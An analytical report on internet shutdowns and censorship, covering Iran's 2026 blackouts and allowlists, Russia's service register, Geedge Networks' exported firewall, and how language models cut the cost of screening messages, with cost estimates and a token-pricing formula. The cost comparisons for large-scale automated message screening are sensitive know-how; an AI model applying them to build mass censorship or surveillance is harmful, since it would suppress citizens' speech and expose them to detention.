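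Nobody has separated the losses caused by the shutdown from those caused by the war. Air strikes and a blockade of Iran's ports would have cut online sales even with a working network. The loss also doesn't grow by the same amount each day, because some customers only postpone a purchase, while a shop that goes bankrupt on day 60 is still losing sales after the network returns on day 88. Chitsaz said that businesses need five or six months to recover their earlier revenue. One programmer told Reuters that many people who sold through Instagram and Telegram "lost everything during this blackout" (Al-Monitor's *Greetings after 88 days Iranians reconnect after long internet shutdown* (2026)).

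A reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate of direct losses is therefore $2.6–3.5 billion, or 0.7–0.9 percent of annual GDP. This excludes the January shutdown, which lasted about 20 days and would add $0.6–0.8 billion at the same daily rate.

### The country's bill and the rulers' bill

Iran's rulers bore only part of the shutdown's cost. If, for illustration, the treasury would have collected 10 percent of the lost money in tax, direct losses of $30–40 million a day cost it $3–4 million a day. Most of the rest fell on people with little protection. Kolahi said that between 300,000 and 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, and that only about 3 percent of the two to three million workers in the digital economy had insurance (bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026)).

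A government can also exempt the firms it most needs from a shutdown. During Iran's blackout, state-backed telecoms companies began selling a service called Internet Pro to approved businesses, and the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. The service brings in money and keeps some foreign trade going. It does much less for domestic sales because, as a spokesman for the country's guilds pointed out, a connected shop cannot sell to customers who are offline.

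Some blocks may even make money for those who want them. In 2016 Saudi Arabia and Morocco blocked calls over apps such as WhatsApp and Skype. According to local news reports, the main reason for the Saudi block was that telecoms companies were losing revenue. West estimated that it cost the country $465 million, but the operators gained from any customer who went back to ordinary phone calls.

Kolahi asked officials what cost-benefit analysis they had done before cutting the network. A security official at the same meeting replied that enemy access to information was a direct threat.

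### Nepal, September 2025

Political backlash can affect rulers more directly. Nepal's ban on 26 social media platforms set off protests, and on 8 September 2025 police opened fire and killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban early the next morning, but crowds set fire to politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that day (Michigan Public's *Nepal's prime minister resigns following violent protests against social media ban* (2025)). At least 77 people died over the two days. A government-backed inquiry later recommended prosecuting Oli (The News' *Nepal report on deadly uprising recommends prosecuting ex-PM* (2026)).

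For Nepal, which has an economy of a little over $40 billion, West's formula for a platform block gives a loss of less than $1 million a day, even with the multiplier. In its first assessment, the new government put the economic damage from the protests at 84.5 billion rupees, or about $587 million (The Wire's *Nepal Government Pegs Economic Loss of GenZ Protests at Almost $587 Million*).

The ban was only partly to blame for all of that. The protesters were also angry about corruption and economic hardship, and the shootings probably did more than the ban to bring down the government. Most platform blocks don't end anyone's career. In January 2026 Uganda cut the internet two days before an election, and President Yoweri Museveni was declared the winner. A ruler has to weigh a small chance of a disaster like Oli's, which is much harder to estimate than lost sales. That chance presumably rises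 when the block affects something that millions of otherwise uninvolved people use every day.

### Sudden blocks and circumvention

A block can also weaken the controls a government already has. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the sudden block to study who got round the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. They collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 percent carried on. Anyone still posting from the mainland needed a VPN or a similar tool.

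Many of these people seem to have been new to VPNs. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. With a VPN they could also open sites that China had blocked for years, and the rate of new Twitter accounts from the mainland rose more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The new Twitter users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, received about 160,000 extra views.

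Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to evade censorship to keep a habit, then come across forbidden political material. In the better-known Streisand effect, an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it, but here Instagram itself lost users. Interest in the protests explains the surge less well, because the protests had begun three days earlier without causing one, and Twitter use in Hong Kong didn't jump similarly. People who tag their location aren't typical users, but the app rankings and Wikipedia figures don't depend on them.

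The block still worked on nearly half of the Instagram users in the sample. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect mainly when censorship is sudden and people have no good substitute for what they lost. A government that tightens censorship slowly, or first builds popular domestic apps, could avoid much of the effect.

Ordinary VPNs don't work during a total blackout because they need an internet connection, but people may prepare for the next blackout or look for satellite links. When Uganda restored the internet in January 2026 but kept social media blocked, demand for VPNs rose to more than 20 times its earlier average. In Iran, the black-market price of a kit for Starlink, a satellite internet service, rose from about $1,000 to more than $5,000. In September 2026 another deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the electricity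 instead (Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Cutting the electricity would cost the government and everyone else far more than cutting the internet.

### Making the figure comparable

Before comparing a figure such as $40.6 million a day with the budget for a censorship or surveillance system, an analyst must decide whose costs to count. The loss to the whole country is the right measure of the harm. To predict what a ruler will do, the analyst needs to estimate lost tax and telecoms income, the cost of exemptions, and the chance of serious unrest multiplied by the loss it would cause the ruler.

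An estimate of a shutdown's cost should compare what happened with what would have happened in the same war or protest with the network still on. It should count losses until businesses recover, but leave out sales that were only delayed. It should also include what people spend to get around the shutdown and what the state must later spend to restore its control. Even the daily figures for Iran differ nearly sixfold, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

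An estimate for targeted control should likewise include equipment and wages, but also count slower connections, businesses that lose foreign services, investors who stay away, and innocent people arrested because of false positives. A comparison with a shutdown must also assume that both achieve the same thing, such as emptying a square on a given night.

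## How states make network control selective

Switching off a mobile mast cuts off everyone connected to it. A state that wants to keep banks online during a shutdown, or block only Instagram, needs equipment that can treat connections differently and a rule for telling them apart. To favour particular people, it also needs to know who is using each connection. Iran has added these abilities step by step since 2019, and outside monitors have documented what changed each time.

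### Iran from 2019 to 2025

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines public measurements from the main groups that monitor the country's internet. Iran has two international gateways. The state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company carries most of the traffic, while a research institute that set up the country's first connection in the 1990s mainly serves universities. The government controls all the major telecoms operators in one way or another. It also runs the National Information Network, a domestic network that can work without a connection to the global internet.

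In November 2019 Iran's authorities cut off the internet mainly by withdrawing routes, as Egypt had in 2011. For about six days nearly everyone lost access to the global internet on both mobile and fixed lines. Networks announce addresses in blocks, so withdrawing a route can cut off a bank along with everyone else in its block.

During the protests of September 2022, the authorities cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines on, which reduced the economic and political damage. These curfews totaled roughly 100 hours over two weeks. Offices could work through the day, but people who had only mobile internet went offline in the evening even if they were not near a protest.

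In June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel, the Iranian authorities left internet routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateway. Routing data still showed Iran as connected, but its international traffic fell by about 90 percent. The gateway equipment returned false answers to requests for the addresses of foreign sites. It allowed only approved protocols, the formats programs use to exchange data, and used deep packet inspection to detect VPNs. Because it filtered each connection separately, selected domestic services could keep working. The government said it was guarding against Israeli cyberattacks. Millions of people kept partial access through circumvention tools.

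Iran's everyday filter uses similar methods. When a phone requests the address of a banned site, the filter returns an address inside the domestic network that leads to a block page. If the phone already has the right address, the filter reads the site's name at the start of the connection and injects a message that closes the connection. Both steps check the site's name against a list. The filter censors some networks nearly completely and others almost not at all, which suggests that the authorities exempt whole networks.

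### The January 2026 blackout: ten days or twenty

The next shutdown began locally. From 29 December 2025, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported outages and severe throttling around commercial districts, government offices and likely protest sites, while nearby areas stayed partly online. According to these reports, the authorities restricted service at individual mobile masts and local exchanges. Phones showed a connection, but apps did not load.

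Cuts this small tend not to show up in national traffic figures, but Aceto and colleagues found a possible trace in Cloudflare's data. By 4 January, traffic that looked human had fallen to about 35 percent of its reference peak, and the share from automated programs had risen. A bad connection could produce this pattern because programs keep retrying after people give up. A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the drop.

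On 8 January Iran extended the internet cut nationwide. Traffic began to fall steeply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. About 98 percent of Iran's main address space was still visible in routing tables, so the authorities were again filtering at the edge of the network. At first they also switched off the domestic network, landlines and the privileged SIM cards that normally give selected users freer access. Although Iran already had an elaborate filter, it responded to the protest movement with a blunter cut than the one it had imposed during the 2025 war.

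Sources disagree about when this shutdown ended, so some say it lasted about 10 days and others about 20. Monitors saw traffic first return on 18 January, ten days after the cut, but it soon dropped back to almost nothing, apart from another brief spike on the 24th. Iranian networks became widely reachable again only late on 26 January, 18 or 19 days after the cut. Cost estimates that multiply a daily loss by the length of the shutdown are twice as high with 20 days as with 10.

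When the network came back, traffic stayed at about 25 percent of its earlier level, and WhatsApp, which had mostly worked before the shutdown, was completely blocked. NetBlocks described the new system as an allowlist. Filterwatch, a project that documents censorship in Iran, listed the foreign services on it, including Google search, Gmail, the app stores, GitHub, Google Maps and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required a circumvention tool.

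NetBlocks did not publish the evidence for its description, but tests by OONI's volunteers support it. The list also did not stop all VPNs from working. Users reported that more of them worked in late January than in the first days of the shutdown.

With an allowlist, the censor does not have to find every new VPN server and every copy of a banned site. AI is supposed to make that work easier, but an allowlist makes most of it unnecessary. It also cuts off everyone who needs a harmless service that is not on the list.

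### Access for approved customers

An allowlist can cover people as well as services. From mid-January 2026, a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce offered international access to applicants who proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. Iranian networks normally put many customers behind one shared address, which makes it hard to apply separate rules to each of them at the gateway. When a customer has a fixed address, a single rule can let that customer's traffic through, and a log of the address's connections shows what one named person did.

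Iran cut off access to the global internet again on 28 February. Connectivity fell to about 4 percent of its usual level, then to about 1 percent a day later. During the 88-day blackout, telecoms companies sold approved businesses a service called Internet Pro, which required customers to consent to surveillance. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) describes the result as a restructured internet in which only a privileged few could reach global platforms.

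Selling access changes who has a reason to object to a shutdown. An exporter cut off from foreign customers may press the government to restore the network for everyone. If the exporter can buy a connection instead, it has less reason to complain and could lose that connection by complaining. Nobody has measured this effect in Iran. The Chamber of Commerce there kept publicising the losses of small online businesses, which suggests that exemptions had not silenced its members.

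*The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes the restoration of internet access as gradual. A month after it began, users reported slower connections than before and had great difficulty opening Instagram and TikTok, even with VPNs (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*). Lawmakers have received a draft bill to tighten censorship and limit access further. Critics compare it to an earlier bill that was abandoned after public controversy (RFE/RL, *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*).

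There is little sign of AI in these controls. Iran restricts access selectively through a state-run gateway, lists of names and protocols, and staff who check identity documents. The clearest use of machine learning that Aceto and colleagues describe is by Cloudflare, one of the monitors, which relies partly on a trained classifier to tell human traffic from automated traffic.

### Russia's list of what stays on

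Russia uses an allowlist during the mobile internet shutdowns that it justifies by the threat of drones. The authorities keep a register of services that are supposed to stay reachable. It favours domestic services, including the state's online services portal and large Russian platforms. Operators have to apply the list on their own networks, so the scheme depends on their compliance. According to Freedom House, President Vladimir Putin consolidated control over internet providers to keep approved sites available during shutdowns.

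During a cut, Russian mobile users can open any site on the register without special status, whereas Internet Pro gives access only to selected customers. The register therefore protects more of the economy. A shop can still sell to mobile customers through an approved marketplace, but a business that depends on an unlisted or foreign site loses them for as long as the cut lasts.

One of the approved services is Max, a state-promoted messenger made by the Russian internet company VK. Since September 2025, phones sold in Russia have had to come with it installed. If Max keeps working during shutdowns while foreign messengers stop, people have a practical reason to switch to it, even if they distrust it. The state has far more leverage over a Russian company than over a foreign one. Unlike a total blackout, a shutdown that exempts approved services can therefore push people towards a platform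 where the state has a better chance of obtaining their messages. It is unclear how many users switched for this reason and how many did so because the app was already on their phone.

A law passed in 2026 lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency, order operators to cut communications. The law makes shutdowns quicker to order and harder for operators to dispute. A 19-day shutdown in Moscow has since tested how long a rich city will tolerate one. The register may have made that shutdown easier to sustain by keeping some everyday services running, although the authorities might have kept it going just as long without the register.

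The register and the FSB's power to order cuts do not need AI either. An official can write the list by hand, and operators can apply it with ordinary filtering equipment.

### Kyrgyzstan's gateway and the satellite gap

Kyrgyzstan is at an earlier stage of the same process. In 2025 the government gave a state company, ElCat, a monopoly on international internet traffic. This lets the government install a filter in one place and leaves it only one company to instruct.

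The monopoly doesn't itself filter anything, and a government might want one for the revenue, but it makes later filtering easier for whoever is in power by then. It also makes the whole country depend on a single company, so a technical fault there could cause as much damage as a deliberate shutdown.

A satellite connection can bypass a national gateway because the user's dish sends data to a satellite, which can pass it to a ground station in another country. States have begun to cut these connections too, and the number of cases rose from four in 2024 to 14 in 2025. These numbers are small, and part of the rise may simply reflect the spread of services such as Starlink, which means there are more connections to cut.

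A government can restrict satellite internet by jamming the signal, seizing the dishes or pressing the satellite company to stop serving the country. Jamming affects everyone in range, and seizures require police officers who know where to look. The company could cut off individual terminals or areas, because it has to know which terminal it is serving and roughly where that terminal is, but it is usually foreign. Here again, the state's control depends mainly on whether it can give orders to whoever runs the connection.

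### A firewall for export

Iran and Russia have spent years building their own systems, but a government can now buy one. In September 2025 someone leaked about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and from MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied many of Geedge's engineers, including its chief technology officer (Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*). Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, helped found Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist.

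InterSecLab, a digital forensics group, had already examined more than 100,000 of the documents with journalists and other organisations. It found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country it could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first client. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, during the Tigray war, and in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The company's job advertisements also mention postings to Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India, but they do not prove that it has contracts there.

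Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, equipment that telecoms operators install to inspect, filter or block the traffic passing through their networks. Security agencies use two other programs, Cyber Narrator and TSG Galaxy, to search the resulting records and turn what they find into new rules. Tong and Cai (2025) report in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* that client governments can set their own rules through a simple interface, such as which VPNs to allow. Local staff therefore don't need to understand the inspection engine, which Geedge updates from China.

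Geedge also keeps a common database of VPN and proxy servers found in all its deployments, so a server that one government discovers can quickly end up on the blocklists of the others. Each new client therefore has less identification work to do, even without any improvement in AI. But clients also lose independence, because Geedge employees manage their systems remotely. InterSecLab found that Geedge employees shared data about clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab.

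There is good evidence that the leaked product is real. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a copy of the gateway from its source code. They identified the protocols it reads and the form of its blocking rules, and found quirks that also appear in the Great Firewall. The match is partial, since only one of the Great Firewall's three known systems for sending false answers to address lookups behaves like Geedge's code (Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*).

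The code is also patchy. In one incident, an update to the database of known apps made the core inspection program restart.

### What the operator can see

Pakistan is the best-documented case. It installed its first Web Monitoring System in 2018 with equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine. After Sandvine pulled out in 2023, under pressure from US sanctions, Geedge took over and at first reused some of Sandvine's hardware. The telecoms regulator runs the new system. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) reports that it was installed at a cable landing station, an international gateway and two telephone exchanges by December 2023, and that its blocklist contains 650,000 web addresses.

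When a connection is encrypted, the operator can see which site someone visited, from which phone and with which SIM card, but can't read the page. Pakistan's national identity database connects the SIM to a person. The operator can also read unencrypted email and web pages, and can insert spyware into those pages on their way to the user.

A separate system intercepts communications. An official enters a phone number and gets that customer's calls, texts and location, and the names of encrypted sites the customer visits. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) estimates that the system can follow more than four million people at once, about 2 percent of the population. The system's main suppliers were German and Emirati. Pakistani law requires warrants, but Amnesty International says court records show that nobody obtained one for information held in this system.

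In Myanmar, 13 telecoms companies are involved in running Geedge's system, which gives the military government access to the online activity of 33.4 million people and can locate a phone in real time from the mast it is using (Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025)). The leak shows Geedge helping the government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Frontiir, one of the internet providers, denies helping with censorship or surveillance.

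Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, argues that Geedge's system helps Myanmar's military find and kill its opponents. The capability is well documented, but as of December 2025 Tong and Cai knew of no direct evidence that anyone had used Geedge's technology to target individual activists there.

Geedge tested more ambitious functions in the Chinese region of Xinjiang from 2022. Its Cyber Narrator tool can graph a person's contacts from their online groups, apps and website visits. It can raise an alert when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM card, phones abroad or uses a circumvention tool. It also maps the locations of a monitored group's members to spot unusual gatherings. Police could use it to learn who is heading for a square before a crowd forms, and might then cut off those people's internet access or detain them while leaving the rest of the district online.

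The same product can also impose ordinary blackouts and control traffic region by region, so buying it does not commit a government to a gentler method. Geedge's clients have kept using shutdowns. In 2024, according to Global Voices, Myanmar's military government ordered 74 and Pakistan had 21 on record.

### What a buyer pays

The leaked files contain little about prices or contract terms. One figure connected with Pakistan's firewall is five billion rupees (about $17.9 million), which media reports suggest went to a wider digital infrastructure programme as bridge finance in November 2023. Amnesty International cites the figure with the same description and found no public tender for the new firewall. The figure is therefore not Geedge's price, and it is not a reliable upper limit because other money may have followed.

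Geedge's revenue rose from $11.1 million in 2018 to $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. These figures cover all its customers, in China and abroad, so no single government can have paid it more than $18.5 million in 2021. The contracts in Pakistan and Myanmar came later and may have been larger.

Both figures suggest that a national filter costs at most tens of millions of dollars to buy, which is modest compared with the $90 million that the OECD estimated Egypt lost in five days offline. The comparison is loose because it sets one country's purchase against another's economic loss and omits running costs. Part of the cost probably recurs, since Geedge has used licensing software from a subsidiary of the French company Thales to put a time limit on clients' access. Thales says that Geedge's products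 do not need its software to function.

Telecoms operators may also pay some of the cost. Pakistan requires operators to have the interception system as a condition of their licences, and they acquired it, although Amnesty International says that public money also funded it. How the state and the operators split the cost is not known. A government that can pass the cost to operators, and through them to their customers, has less reason to compare it with the cost of a shutdown.

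### Machine learning inside the filters

InterSecLab's list of capabilities, quoted in OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries*, includes flagging suspicious traffic patterns and giving each internet user a reputation score. Either could use machine learning or just a few fixed rules, such as adding ten points for every use of a VPN, and it is unclear from the list which method is used.

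Lantern (2026), which makes a circumvention tool, published an index of the leak that gives more specific evidence. The index quotes a ticket from Geedge's internal fault-tracking system about a test site in Xinjiang. Equipment there was running a machine-learning model that tried to recognise voice calls in encrypted traffic from the traffic's behaviour. The equipment was losing packets until engineers switched the model off. Other entries describe MESA Lab engineers decrypting their own test traffic in 2020 to label training examples automatically.

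A program compiled the index, so its interpretations need checking, but the index reproduces the ticket's Chinese text. If the account is right, Geedge had a working classifier for encrypted traffic and could run the firewall without it. The site was handling 25 to 70 gigabits a second. Another entry lists the total bandwidth of one mobile operator in Xinjiang as 4,400 gigabits a second, so the problem appeared at no more than 1.6 percent of that operator's capacity. But according to the ticket, the problem arose because parts of the software delayed each other, which better programming might fix.

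Errors are another reason to prefer lists. Suppose a country makes a billion connections a day and a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand. The classifier would block a million legitimate connections daily, including some payments, with no human reader to catch the mistakes. A list of banned names also blocks some legitimate connections, but an official can see which entry caused the problem and delete it.

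Classifiers become more useful when blocklists stop working. Some circumvention tools disguise their traffic as something ordinary, which may leave no fixed name or signature to match, only statistical differences in size and timing. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) calls for more scrutiny of filtering based on machine learning because of its growing influence. It also points out that indirect methods, such as slowing a connection, are harder for users to notice than a block and provoke a milder reaction. A state could combine the two by slowing any traffic a classifier flags, and a false positive would then look like a bad connection.

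Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, plans to go further by buying a system that uses AI to filter traffic. The plan does not establish how accurate the system will be, whether it can keep up with national traffic, or how much it will add to the inspection equipment that Russian operators already have.

Pakistan's experience is a reason to doubt such plans. Its first Web Monitoring System was supposed to crawl the internet and pick out "immoral" content by keyword. According to Amnesty International, the technology was not ready and that part did not really work, although the system did block sites. Language models have since made it much easier to judge what a page means, which is a different task from sorting packets.

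## What AI does to the cost of censorship

Most of the work of censoring a platform is reading. Someone has to find posts that might be forbidden, judge them, remove the ones that are, and review mistakes. For years people did most of this by hand, which limited how much a state could censor.

### What human censors removed

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 and kept checking which ones had disappeared. The posts covered 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. They collected about 3.7 million posts and took a random sample of 127,283 to analyze more closely. They could copy posts before the censors reached them because their system was automated, while the censors were reading by hand.

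Censors were no more likely to delete posts that harshly criticized the government or its leaders than other posts. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, and during those events they removed supportive posts as well as critical ones. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to prevent collective action. Their data exclude Weibo's short posts and anything a keyword filter had already blocked, and the rules may have changed since 2011.

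If they are right, censors have to follow the news as well as understand the words of a post, and so do the people who label examples for a classifier. A complaint about wages at a factory may be harmless one day and forbidden the next because the workers have walked out.

Censorship took a lot of people. King and colleagues give estimates of up to 1,000 censors at each website, 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors, and 250,000 to 300,000 members of the "50 Cent Party", who are better known for posting pro-government comments than for censoring.

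### Lists, classifiers and language models

Keyword lists mainly help censors find posts. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) identified more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China, including Microsoft's Bing. People must keep adding to such lists. Chinese users mocked the official policy of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds like "harmonious" in Mandarin, and the filters let it through until someone noticed.

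Censors still use keyword lists, which can easily be mistaken for AI. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", which never arrived. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law cites this as an example of censorship enabled by AI (Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*). But when a second user tried the same phrase, that message didn't arrive either, which is what a simple keyword rule would produce.

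A trained classifier can replace some human judgment about what to censor. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 to predict which ones Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia had censored. The best model scored about 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing censored posts and flagging the wrong ones. The best scores were around 86 for India and Russia, which had about 5,000 examples each, compared with more than 36,000 for each of the other countries. The smallest model scored almost zero for both India and Russia.

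Yadav and colleagues also tested larger general-purpose models from 2024 without giving them labelled examples, and these scored only 18 to 54. But those models are now old, and they had to guess what five governments had censored, which is harder than following the written rules a censor would normally give them.

Platforms could already remove a post quickly once someone had decided to. With AI, that decision comes earlier, often before anyone else has seen the post. *The party's AI*, a 2025 report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a system sold by the search company Baidu that estimates how likely each upload is to break the rules. Depending on the score, the system blocks the upload, slows its spread or queues it for human review. Platforms can also push a post down the search results or bury it among the comments. The author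 may never notice, so a platform can suppress borderline posts with less risk of complaints.

People still have to review content, though AI can organise their work. Baidu's review software sorts flagged items into high-risk and standard queues. Human reviewers judge satire and coded speech, and their decisions are used to retrain the classifier. This description comes largely from Baidu's marketing, so it is weaker evidence of how well the software works than of what the company sells.

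### Reading a billion messages a day

If people on a country's platforms send a billion messages a day and a reviewer needs five seconds for each, reading them all would take about 174,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025, in which the most common pay was ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month, or about $420 to $840. At those rates, the 174,000 reviewers would cost $0.9 billion to $1.75 billion a year if they worked seven days a week. With a five-day week, the platforms would need more reviewers to cover every day, and the cost would be 40 percent higher.

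Companies that offer language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. If an average message is 50 tokens long, a billion messages come to 50 billion tokens. The model also has to process its instructions, so the yearly bill is

365 × *N* × (*m* + *i* ÷ *b*) × *p*

where *N* is the number of messages a day, *m* the tokens in a message, *i* the tokens in the instructions, *b* the number of messages that share one copy of the instructions, and *p* the price of a token. The few tokens in each answer add a little more.

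The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* compares prices of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones, presumably per million tokens, the usual unit. At $4.40, the messages alone would cost $220,000 a day, or $80 million a year, before the 500 tokens of instructions that the table adds.

| Method | Daily workload | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 174,000 reviewers | $0.9–1.75 billion |
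| Model reads everything, with instructions repeated for each message | 550 billion tokens | $883 million |
| Model reads everything, 20 messages to a copy of the instructions | 75 billion tokens | $120 million |
| Cheap classifier first, model reads the 5 percent it passes on | 27.5 billion tokens | $44 million |
| People check 10 million false positives | 1,700 reviewers | $9–17 million |

A language model used carelessly could therefore cost as much as the low-paid workers it was meant to replace. Grouping the messages cuts the cost by more than 80 percent, and screening them first with a classifier cuts it by 95 percent. Using a small model, at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, would reduce the $883 million to $20 million. A state or platform could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens.

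The last row of the table shows the extra work that automation creates. If the system wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, it produces about 10 million false positives a day. Checking each for five seconds takes about 1,700 reviewers, or 1 percent of the original workforce. If reviewers need 30 seconds because they have to read the whole conversation, the number rises to about 10,400. A censor could also save these reviewers' wages by skipping the checks, but the system would then delete 10 million harmless messages a day.

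*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that the trade-off between wrongly removing posts and missing others leads to "threshold whiplash", in which rulers tighten control until it provokes a backlash, loosen it abruptly and then tighten it again. Cheaper computing does not remove this problem, which comes from errors in judgement rather than the cost of reading posts.

The table also overstates the saving, because no government was paying people to read every message. Censors read what the filters and their own searches turned up. AI may therefore leave the budget about the same while letting censors check private chats, images and voice messages that nobody had time to check before.

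### Evidence from China

In early 2025 Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the dataset at 300 gigabytes, with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. China Media Project (2025), a research group, examined a small part of it. Each article came with the same instruction telling a language model to act as a careful annotator for "public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories.

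The three categories marked as most important were military matters, social developments and current affairs, and others included sport and culture. The only example given in any category was Taiwan's political situation. Most of the articles dated from February to December 2024. They included advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The sorting wasn't always consistent, and articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two categories.

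This is good evidence that someone was using language models, or preparing to, for work that Chinese monitoring companies had paid people to do. It is weaker evidence of automatic deletion, because the model's output was a category, not an order to delete. The results might have gone into reports for local governments, which were 57 percent of the monitoring industry's clients in 2013. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu made the dataset or establish whether regulators had asked for the categories.

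Repeating the instruction with every article is the expensive arrangement in the table, but it raises the cost by a smaller proportion here because a news article is much longer than a chat message.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, while people handle the cases that need political judgement. In job advertisements, employers ask for reviewers with "political acumen" and a sense of what news is sensitive. They also expect reviewers to report the software's mistakes and new slang to the engineers, so the lowest-paid staff help to automate their own jobs. More than 3,000 human resources companies were recruiting or supplying censorship workers in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research that Ryan and colleagues cite.

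The Insider goes further, saying that AI has removed the need for large numbers of human moderators. The job advertisements are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since companies were still hiring in 2025. But a company may advertise jobs while its total staff shrinks, and neither source gives annual numbers of reviewers.

The market for these tools may matter more than the savings at any one company. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Baidu sell their systems to smaller firms. A small forum that could not train its own classifier can now rent one, so the state can enforce the same rules on small sites as on large ones.

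Chinese commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because few customers will pay for better ones. Companies advertise for reviewers who can read those languages, and the state funds research into models built for them. Censoring a message in Tibetan therefore probably still costs much more than censoring one in Mandarin.

### Yang's data problem

Censorship also degrades the data used to train censorship software. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment keep their opinions to themselves or express them in coded language, so their posts contain few clear examples of the speech the state wants to catch. As repression increases, models trained on those posts get worse at censoring.

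*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test in which Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company that Yang did not name. The model's accuracy fell as repression increased. It fell most during political crises, when people say things they had previously kept quiet and a government most needs the software to work.

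Adding more posts from inside China barely improved accuracy. A hypothetical example shows why. If one post in 1,000 is frank, a sample of 10 million contains 10,000 frank posts. If fear cuts the rate to one in 100,000, the same sample contains only 100. Collecting ten times as many posts raises that to 1,000, but they still come from the few people bold enough to write them, on subjects that people dare to mention.

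Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped much more, because users had written more freely there. Data from uncensored foreign platforms can thus make domestic censorship more accurate. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more generally in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to governments that use AI for repression.

Law is more skeptical of using foreign data. People on Weibo use slang and coded references that don't appear on Twitter, and Law cites academic simulations in which foreign data failed to make up for the bias in domestic data. Both accounts can be right if foreign data improve a model considerably but leave it worse than it would be with honest domestic data. Paying foreign workers to write or label examples has the same problem, because they often don't understand the slang.

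An earlier experiment supports the idea that censored text changes what a program learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one set of word embeddings on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China often blocks. Word embeddings represent words as numbers based on the words around them. The two sets linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives.

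Deletion is probably a less serious problem for a platform than for an outside researcher, because the platform can keep a copy of each deleted post as a labelled example. The platform permanently lacks only what people never wrote, so self-censorship should do more damage to its models than deletion does.

### Training on the open web

Current language models learn from text gathered across the web, much of it from countries with little censorship. That text includes open discussion of the Tiananmen Square crackdown and Tibetan independence, so the models don't need to get it from Weibo users. In effect, their training data already includes the foreign data that Yang had to add. This should considerably reduce the data problem for familiar subjects.

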